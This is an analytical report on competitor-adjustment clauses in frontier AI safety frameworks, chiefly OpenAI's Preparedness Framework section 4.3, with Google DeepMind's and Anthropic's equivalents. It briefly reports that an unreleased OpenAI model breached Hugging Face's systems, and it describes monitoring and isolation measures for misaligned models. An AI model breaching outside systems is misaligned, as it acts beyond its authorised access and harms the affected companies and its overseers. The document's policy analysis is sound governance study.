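# Competitor-adjustment clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks, and how a developer could know a rival's safeguards

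## Safety frameworks and the reasoning behind competitor-adjustment clauses

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities it would treat as severely dangerous in its most advanced ("frontier") models. It also describes the protections the developer will have in place before it builds or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one.

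Some frameworks contain a competitor-adjustment clause, which lets the developer weaken its required safeguards because of what another developer does or fails to do. OpenAI's clause, adopted in April 2025, is the most detailed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen frameworks explicitly or implicitly use rivals' models as a baseline for judging the company's own risk. The six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. To invoke a competitor-adjustment clause, a company has to know how well a rival protects its model, but it can't see much of that protection.

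### The if-then structure

Most frameworks are built around a conditional rule. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development until it does. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, sees it as a compromise. The expensive obligations apply only once a model is dangerous enough to need them, so people can accept the rule whether they expect that danger soon or never.

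Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the obligations begin, when it gives a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests a chance above 10 per cent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Past this threshold, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, its trained numerical parameters, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

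It is hard to measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The direct experiment would have novices try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use laboratory tasks with harmless organisms or, far more often, questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be close. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems to be approaching the threshold.

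OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI then requires strong security for the model's weights, and protections against misuse before release. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI then commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

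The structure was tested in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had neither confirmed this nor ruled it out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This pause was narrower than the general halt the framework prescribes for a confirmed Critical model, but it came before any confirmation. Even with full access to Astra, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model met the threshold. The company was already rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, so the April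 2025 wording may not last.

### Kinds of safeguard

The "then" half of the rule covers protections against three different sources of harm: a malicious user, a thief and the model itself.

Misuse protections target malicious users. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a refusal. They also monitor use to catch what gets through, and they may reserve the riskiest functions for people they have vetted. Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers of protection it was planning in October 2024: controls on who gets which kind of access, automatic classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of finished exchanges, and a procedure for finding and quickly patching new jailbreaks.

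Weight security is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic's plans for it included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights, dividing staff into clearance levels and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Misuse protections depend on this security because, as Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) points out, anyone who holds the weights can remove most of the other safeguards.

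The remaining protections deal with a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. According to OpenAI, a developer could argue that the model is incapable of acting alone, or that testing shows it reliably follows human values and instructions. Failing that, the developer could argue that people and other AI systems watch the model's actions closely enough to stop it, or that the surrounding software denies it the access it would need. These measures have expanded since July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models in isolated computing environments with no live internet access, and monitoring every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

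A paying customer sees when a model refuses requests but learns nothing about who can copy its weights or what it could access during training.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is the risk with the model in the world minus the risk in some baseline situation without it. Developers often prefer to estimate marginal risk because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data for estimating the total. Williams and colleagues think this preference is generally sensible. But marginal risk is undefined until someone picks a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result.

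In an invented example, a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1 per cent chance of making a known pathogen. The chance rises to 6 per cent with the company's previous model and 8 per cent with its new model without safeguards. A rival's current model, which has no misuse protections, also gives 8 per cent. Releasing the new model without safeguards therefore adds 7 percentage points of risk relative to 2021, 2 points relative to the previous model and none relative to the rival's model.

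All of these baselines have counterparts in practice. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons assistance uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons. As an example of comparing a model with the same company's earlier one, Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

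OpenAI measures a model's capability against a fixed 2021 baseline, which means that risk added by the whole industry since then still counts. Its competitor-adjustment clause, however, lets it set the level of safeguards partly by reference to what rivals have released. That baseline moves, and each careless release makes the next one look less harmful by comparison. A model could therefore keep its High capability rating while OpenAI reduced the protections that the rating calls for. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews capabilities and safeguards and advises the leadership, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

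In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". That is an absolute standard, although the same policy contained a clause for relaxing it. The 2026 version instead starts from the risk that all developers create together. In it, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is limited. A reader who is told both the absolute and the marginal risk is much harder to mislead than one who is told only one of them.

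### The case for the clauses

The companies' simplest argument is that if one of two equally capable models has no protection against misuse, someone planning an attack will use that one, so strict safeguards on the other add little safety. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic's 2025 clause rested on the claim that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to theft and calls security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions lose much of their social value unless the rest of the field takes them too. Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning is intuitive. How much it justifies depends on whether attackers would find and use the rival's model, which varies with the kind of harm.

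Anthropic also argued in 2026 that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky had made the point in 2024, recommending that early voluntary frameworks contain "escape clauses" for cases where a developer outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. He disclosed in the same paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

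This second argument is harder to check. The substitution argument depends on facts about a rival's model, some of which an outsider could in principle test. The argument from influence depends on a forecast that the world is safer with this particular company at the front, and most companies will believe that of themselves. Still, independent observers do not dismiss it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective-action problem is real, and they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would break. They also think that a promise to pause at a threshold gives a developer a reason not to declare the threshold crossed, and that an escape clause gives it a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small when it isn't.

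Safeguards take time and are expensive, so a company also saves time and money by matching a laxer rival. Williams and colleagues found no framework that gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for the clause, but they think companies may well be considering it.

Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it drop safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They note partial precedents, however. In biosecurity, once several laboratories work with a virus, one more may add comparatively little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation. In European transport, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. GAMAB keeps standards high because it compares the new system with good current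 practice, whereas a competitor-adjustment clause compares a developer with a poorly protected rival.

The aviation analogy is somewhat unfair to the AI companies. An attacker can pick whichever model has the weakest protections, so a careless developer reduces what a careful one can achieve, whereas one airline's poor maintenance does not make another airline's planes less safe. The analogy works better for harms to a model's own users, such as bad health advice, which grow with the number of people exposed. It also shows a difference in who decides, since the aviation company in the example has to convince a regulator, while an AI developer applying its own clause has to convince its own leadership.

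### What a developer would have to establish

Williams and colleagues break the claim behind such a clause into three questions, each of which needs a yes before the developer relaxes anything:

1. Has the rival's model crossed a capability threshold?
2. Does the rival lack equivalent safeguards?
3. Would relaxing one's own safeguards leave overall risk, the total from all developers' models together, essentially unchanged?

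The likely mistakes would all lead a company to remove protections it should have kept. It may overrate a rival's model because it relies on the rival's publicity, underrate the rival's safeguards because the rival keeps them confidential, or assume too readily that its own relaxed model would add nothing to the danger. Williams and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make these errors more likely. A company that is 80 per cent sure of each of its three answers has only about an even chance of being right on all of them, if the doubts are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). As of October 2025, no company had explained in its framework how it would answer the questions.

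OpenAI adds two duties that apply after the three questions are answered. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim, to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company uses another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. Staying more protective than a rival requires more knowledge than answering the three questions. The second question requires a company to find only that the rival falls short of the company's own standard, but to stay more protective afterwards, the company also needs to know how far short the rival falls and to notice when that changes.

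## What OpenAI's clause permits and what it requires first

OpenAI's competitor-adjustment clause is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, one paragraph and three bullet points under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer acts in the way the clause describes, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself, but does not have to. The framework does not define several of the terms on which this permission depends.

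### The trigger

The clause applies when another frontier developer "might develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without "comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". The capability must be in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

The clause uses the word "develop", so a model that exists only on the rival's own servers can count. Counting such a model fits awkwardly with the substitution argument, since an attacker outside the company cannot use it. It makes more sense for other harms, because a thief could steal a poorly guarded model before its release, and a misaligned model could do damage from inside its developer's systems. OpenAI does not separate these cases, and unreleased models would be the hardest for it to learn about.

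OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a narrower trigger than the clause does. It refers to a rival that "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", and the change log at the back of the framework also mentions only a release. But the clause is the operative text, and it includes the word "develop", so OpenAI could invoke it over a rival's internal model. Critics could fairly answer that the company had described a narrower clause to the public.

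"Comparable" is the vaguest term in the trigger. OpenAI measures a rival's safeguards against OpenAI's own commitments, which differ by area. For a High model in biology, they are the weight security and misuse protections described earlier. In cybersecurity, OpenAI adds protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls, so a rival could fall short only on security, the kind of safeguard outsiders see least of.

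Even where the commitments are fuller, a list of measures would not show whether two companies' protections are comparable. OpenAI accepts several ways of showing, alone or in combination, that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists their requests, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people get access. A rival with weak refusals but very strict customer vetting might therefore meet OpenAI's standard, even though a tester who looked only at refusals would conclude that it didn't. The framework's appendix gives examples of suitable measures, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist.

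The April 2025 text contains no standard for Critical models, only a promise to halt development until there is one. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap. Without a standard, there was nothing to compare a rival's safeguards with at that level.

### Proof and scope

OpenAI may adjust only if it is "able to rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred. It doesn't specify how confident it must be or what kinds of evidence are acceptable, and it doesn't provide for an outside reviewer. Its treatment of its own models suggests what rigour could mean. To measure a capability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. For safeguards, it compiles a report on how well each one works, what risk remains and what the evidence leaves out. OpenAI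 has no such access to a competitor's model, so it must be applying a weaker standard to rivals than to itself, and the framework doesn't specify how much weaker.

The announcement also differs from the framework in what OpenAI has to confirm. In the announcement, OpenAI promises to confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed". The framework requires it to confirm only the rival's conduct, which "could" raise the baseline risk. A rival might satisfy the words of the clause by offering an unprotected model to a few dozen research partners, even though this would change the danger very little.

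In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the proposal, OpenAI cited its recent pause in training as a safety choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If OpenAI doesn't know whether its rivals' standards are comparable, it cannot rigorously confirm that they aren't. However, it was arguing for shared rules at the time, and it may know more about one particular rival than about the field.

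The adjustment applies only "in that capability area". If a rival releases an unprotected model with dangerous biological skills, OpenAI may reconsider its biological safeguards but must leave its cybersecurity safeguards as they are. Within an area, OpenAI may relax a different kind of safeguard from the one its rival lacks, and the two models need not have crossed the same threshold. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI weaken weight security for a Critical model because a rival's High model has poor resistance to jailbreaks. The word "accordingly" implies some proportion between the rival's failing and OpenAI's response, and the condition on overall risk ought to rule out a mismatch that bad, but both checks depend on OpenAI's own judgement.

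The clause also has no expiry date, and it doesn't restore the old requirement when the rival repairs its model. But OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so after the repair OpenAI would have to raise them part of the way toward their earlier level.

### The conditions

Even after confirming the scenario, OpenAI may adjust "only if" it meets every condition in the list that follows.

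OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It compares a world that already contains the rival's model with the same world under weaker OpenAI safeguards, so the danger the rival has added does not count against the adjustment. A higher chance of attacks that kill two hundred people each would not count either, because such attacks fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI does not say how large an increase would be meaningful.

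OpenAI must "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". The present tense suggests that the notice should accompany the change, but the clause sets no deadline. OpenAI need not name the rival, publish its evidence or identify the safeguard it is weakening, so a single sentence on its website would satisfy the wording.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its own protections stronger than the rival's and "share information to validate this claim". It has no such duty to support its other conclusions, that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards fall short and that overall risk will stay about the same. OpenAI could hardly show that its protections are stronger without revealing some of what it knows about the rival's. But the clause does not specify who should receive the information, and a confidential briefing to a government might be enough. The announcement omits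 the duty to share information.

### Who decides

Section 4.3 uses "we" throughout and does not specify who decides, so OpenAI's general decision rules apply. Under these rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

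The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework does not require the board to approve an adjustment before it takes effect.

No one outside the company has to agree either. OpenAI may invite third parties to test its models and safeguards, and the SAG may ask for independent expert opinions, but both steps are optional. The provisions on third-party testing cover only OpenAI's own models, so no outside check is planned for the evidence about the rival, which is probably the weakest part of the case.

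It is also unclear who would examine competitors, since the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives no team that job. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* from December 2023, a Preparedness team carried out the technical work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

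### How the press read the clause

Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a rival "had already released a similar model". The clause does extend to Critical systems, which some readers of the announcement could have missed. But the rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet all the conditions.

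Section 4.2 also allows OpenAI to release a Critical model, whatever its rivals do, once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both during development and at release. OpenAI took this approach with Astra in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classed the model as Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. A rival's conduct can change how strong those safeguards have to be. The Fortune reading still has some merit, because the promise to halt development at Critical lasts until OpenAI specifies an adequate standard, and OpenAI could specify it sooner if it had used section 4.3 to lower that standard.

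Goldman and Kahn added that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The old and new ratings are only loosely comparable. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI rated a model again with its safeguards in place, a method it called flawed in its 2025 change log. High and Critical now describe what a model can do before any safeguards, so a High model with good protections isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that would have passed under the old rule.

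Much of the alarm came from a shortened quotation. Fortune quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" but stopped before the next sentence, which contains the conditions, and then cited critics who warned of a race to the bottom. Another article, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), quoted both sentences. Both came from OpenAI's announcement, so they lacked the word "develop" and the duty to share information.

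### Baseline risk in section 4.2

Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a more routine way. Whenever the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the threats that capability creates and how well the safeguards work. Under section 4.2, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The SAG estimates this baseline by reviewing other developers' deployed models that have crossed a threshold, along with "any public evidence" of their safeguards. None of section 4.3's conditions apply to this review.

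| | Section 4.3 (the clause) | Section 4.2 (baseline risk) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After a rival's system meets the trigger | Whenever the SAG judges a deployment's safeguards |
| Rival systems that count | Developed or released | Deployed |
| Evidence on the rival's safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" | "Any public evidence" |
| Public acknowledgement | Required | No specific duty |
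| Safeguards stronger than the rival's | Required, with supporting information | Not required |

This could allow an adjustment that OpenAI never announces. In the invented example from earlier, a rival's unprotected model gave a novice an 8 per cent chance of making a known pathogen. Suppose OpenAI's new model gives 2 per cent with its full safeguards and 5 per cent with a weaker set. Before the rival's release, the SAG would probably reject the weaker set. Afterwards, it could reason that novices can already get 8 per cent elsewhere and find the weaker set sufficient. OpenAI would then have weakened its protections because of a rival while formally applying the same test.

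The text gives this reading some support. Baseline risk is one of the grounds for the SAG's finding, and there would be little reason to list it if it could never affect the result. The change log also lists "the context of other systems available on the market" separately from OpenAI's approach to a rival's release, which suggests that they are different mechanisms.

The opposite reading relies on the words "only if" in section 4.3. Conditions on lowering safeguards in response to a rival would be pointless if the SAG could reach the same result without meeting them. Lawyers commonly resolve such conflicts by letting the specific provision govern the general one. On this reading, the SAG uses baseline risk to understand the threat, and OpenAI must meet the conditions in section 4.3 before it lowers a requirement. Knowledge of rivals' models could also lead the SAG to ask for more protection,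 for example if attackers could use a rival's model for steps OpenAI's model refuses to help with. The framework also requires misuse protections "meeting High standard" for a model with High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and section 4.2 contains no power to waive that.

The restrictive reading fits the document as a whole better, but it is less secure in practice because the SAG decides what meets the High standard, and the word "sufficiently" gives it wide discretion. An SAG member could sincerely believe that the group was making an ordinary judgement about risk when it was in fact lowering safeguards to match a competitor's.

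Either reading would require some disclosure. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If a rival's weak safeguards were decisive, they should therefore appear in the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that OpenAI publishes with a model. OpenAI may summarise or redact such material to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can also ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation. An outsider would have to read closely to find an adjustment made through section 4.2, with no notice that anything had changed.

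### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The competitor-adjustment clause is still in the Preparedness Framework, and the new policy has no equivalent.

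The new policy mentions other developers only as a source of information. OpenAI lists "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models" among the inputs to its risk assessments. If the risk that remains with a model's safeguards in place exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures sufficiently reduce that risk, and the policy makes no exception for cases where a rival behaves worse.

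The Frontier Governance Framework is the policy that OpenAI designates for the California law and must therefore follow. Its upper two risk tiers for biology and cybersecurity largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, so a model that benefited from section 4.3 would usually face the framework's rule as well. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might therefore satisfy section 4.3 and still be unable to release the model under the Frontier Governance Framework.

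The obstacle isn't firm. OpenAI puts no number on "acceptable levels", and its market analyses could influence what it accepts, much as baseline risk could under section 4.2. The legal framework also deals mainly with models that OpenAI releases externally, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers more of the development process. And OpenAI can amend the legal framework, but it commits to publishing any material change and its justification within 30 days, so it would have to add a competitor-adjustment clause publicly.

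### The rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, writing that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. It intended to involve outside organisations, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. It gave no date for a new version and did not mention sections 4.2 or 4.3.

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its September assessment of Astra applied the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for structured safety arguments that a developer should make before continuing a training run, and OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model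 guidelines* reported an October revision to a different policy, the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. In November, OpenAI published a longer account of its safety practices. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that account, describes continued work on safety cases and a system for halting research workloads within 35 seconds.

The April 2025 wording of both sections therefore appears to remain in force. In section 4.4 of the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It did not promise to do so, and Astra reached that level before an update. As a result, OpenAI has had a Critical model under a framework it wrote when it had none. The framework's competitor clause covers Critical systems, but its standard for protecting them is unfinished.

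The changes OpenAI has described so far concern training: isolated computing environments, monitoring of a model's internal activity, and stronger evidence of alignment before a run continues. If these become formal commitments, they also become part of the standard for judging whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. The clause would then depend more on what happens inside another company's training operation, which no customer or outside tester can observe.

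Altman and Brockman's proposal responds differently to the same competitive pressure. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and common standards would keep the more careful companies from losing ground. Such standards could give "comparable" a definite meaning. But the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, as InfoCom noted, and OpenAI has not indicated whether it would give up section 4.3 if the industry adopted the proposal.

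## The clauses of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers

OpenAI confined its competitor-adjustment clause to one section and attached conditions to it. Other developers let rivals influence their safeguards in less visible ways. Google DeepMind considers competitors' models in its ordinary release decisions. Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's until February 2026, when it reduced what it promises to do alone and so no longer needed the exception. At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's model can affect whether the company's own model counts as dangerous.

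### Google DeepMind's changing text

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, and Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors' models in it. The comparison first appeared in February 2025, in version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google presented some safeguards as recommendations to the industry because it held that they work well only if the whole field adopts them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

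This was much looser than OpenAI's clause. The protocols included the tests for dangerous capabilities as well as the safeguards, so a literal reading would have let Google stop testing its models because others did not test theirs. No rival had to build or release anything dangerous first, and Google did not say how many developers would have to decline to adopt such protocols before it reconsidered. A more charitable reading is that Google was calling for common standards, which would explain why the sentence appeared in the introduction. But a company under commercial pressure could have relied on the sentence.

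Version 2.0 also let Google adjust the level of security it recommended for a model's weights if the model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under this clause, the track record of other models was evidence of how dangerous a capability was. If people had used similar models for a year without a disaster, the capability was perhaps less dangerous than Google had feared.

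In September 2025, Google dropped the "may depend on" sentence from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It kept the claim that its safeguards would effectively protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It also rewrote the provision on security levels to refer to publicly available models "that have weaker security". This made a competitor's weaker security a reason for Google to do less, whether or not the competitor's model had proved harmless.

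In the same revision, Google allowed reviewers assessing misuse protections to consider whether another company's public model had reached the same capability threshold (which Google calls a Critical Capability Level, or CCL) with less effective protections. If so, releasing Google's own model was "less likely to materially increase risk". The deleted sentence was broad and vague, whereas these provisions are part of the test a model must pass before release. The September revision therefore probably gave rivals' behaviour more influence over Google's decisions, although the deletion on its own suggests the opposite.

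Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps both comparisons but tightens some of the surrounding text. It presents the criteria for acceptable risk as conditions, whereas version 3.0 introduced them with "for example". In version 3.0, one example of evidence in a model's favour was a test result suggesting that its safeguards made it substantially less risky than the same model without any. The equivalent example in version 3.1 is a finding that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all.

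Google lists rivals' models as a factor for misuse protections, but not for the measures that keep a model from undermining human control or that manage the dangers of automated AI research. This makes sense, because a badly supervised model at Google is no safer when another company has one too. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction.

### Why the argument suits weight security

Google applies its comparison with other models' security to every threshold. The reasoning behind these clauses is strongest for weight security, because a thief needs only one copy of a capable model. The thief can remove the model's trained refusals and run it where no developer can monitor its use or close an account, and the developer cannot take the copy back. If several companies hold equally capable models, society's protection therefore depends heavily on the least secure of them.

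In a hypothetical example, five companies hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen this year. The chance of at least one theft is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If one company halves its risk, that chance falls only to 63 per cent, but if all five do, it falls to 41 per cent. If one company publishes its weights, attackers can get such a model whatever the other four do.

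Misuse protections are different because a company that hosts its own model can repair them. A rival whose model gives dangerous advice today may patch the weakness next week and ban the people who exploited it. If Google had relaxed its own protections in the meantime, attackers could still use Google's model. Williams and colleagues see a similar division in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code appears to let developers measure security risks against openly available models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for the risks that misuse protections address.

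Even for security, the argument has limits. In the example, a company that let its own risk of theft rise from 20 to 40 per cent would raise the total risk from 67 to 75 per cent, so carelessness still adds risk when rivals are also imperfect. A second theft could also arm a second group of attackers. The reasoning fails for a model that is clearly better than its rivals, since a thief would have good reason to prefer it. Google allows for this by requiring that the models' capabilities not be meaningfully different.

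Google's own commitment still depends on the field at the most demanding security levels. Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades security by the strength of the attackers it should withstand. It recommends "Security Level 2+", meant to withstand insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states, for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Google adds that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". This caveat was already in version 2.0 and is the closest remaining equivalent of the deleted sentence.

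Google could use the claim that security works only collectively to press others to match a high standard, or to excuse itself from meeting one. The framework does not rule out the second use.

### What Google's text leaves open

Google's reviewers may take account of a competitor's weaker protections, but Google sets no standard of proof for confirming them and acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Limiting the comparison to publicly available models helps somewhat, because Google can test how those models respond. It helps much less with security, since a developer can release a model publicly while keeping secret how it protects the weights.

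Google's framework sets no minimum security level either, because Google may go below its recommended level if its security matches that of similar models. It does not specify whether it means the best-protected of those models, a typical one or the worst. If matching the worst is enough, the comparison offers almost no protection. OpenAI has to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it cites, whereas Google only has to match similar models. Google's recommended levels also already reflect a trade-off with what it calls costs to innovation, so lowering security to match rivals would be a second reduction on top of the one made for cost.

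Google does not promise to tell the public when a comparison with a rival affects its decision. If a model that has reached a critical threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities. It might never share information in a case involving a competitor, because its reviewers could conclude that the added risk was small and fully mitigated. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, makes the decision.

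In all these respects, Google's approach is closer to OpenAI's routine review of baseline risk than to OpenAI's formal clause. Google's process has no step for declaring an adjustment. Google weighs a rival's weak safeguards as one factor among several, and an outsider reading its conclusion might not be able to tell how much that factor counted.

### Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a much narrower exception. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as one in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The exception was defensive, allowing Anthropic to take a risk with its own models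 to prevent a worse one.

The October 2024 clause had a different purpose and a much lower bar. It applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. Unlike the 2023 exception, the clause did not require the rival to be a bad actor or Anthropic's model to help against it. Anthropic would urge the United States to regulate so that the total risk fell to an acceptable level, whereas the 2023 exception had it consult officials before acting.

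Because of the words "on track", Anthropic could have invoked this clause over a model that a rival had not finished. It would then have had to predict both the model's abilities and the protections the rival would add. Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 revision.

### The 2026 policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole structure of its policy, which had combined a demanding rule with an exception in case rivals were careless. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do "regardless of what any other company does" from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds promises to do more in certain circumstances.

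Anthropic sets out the two levels side by side in version 3.4, effective from July 2026. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections of its third AI Safety Level, "ASL-3". These include the classifiers and access controls described earlier and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic also expects to meet its recommendation for the industry at this threshold.

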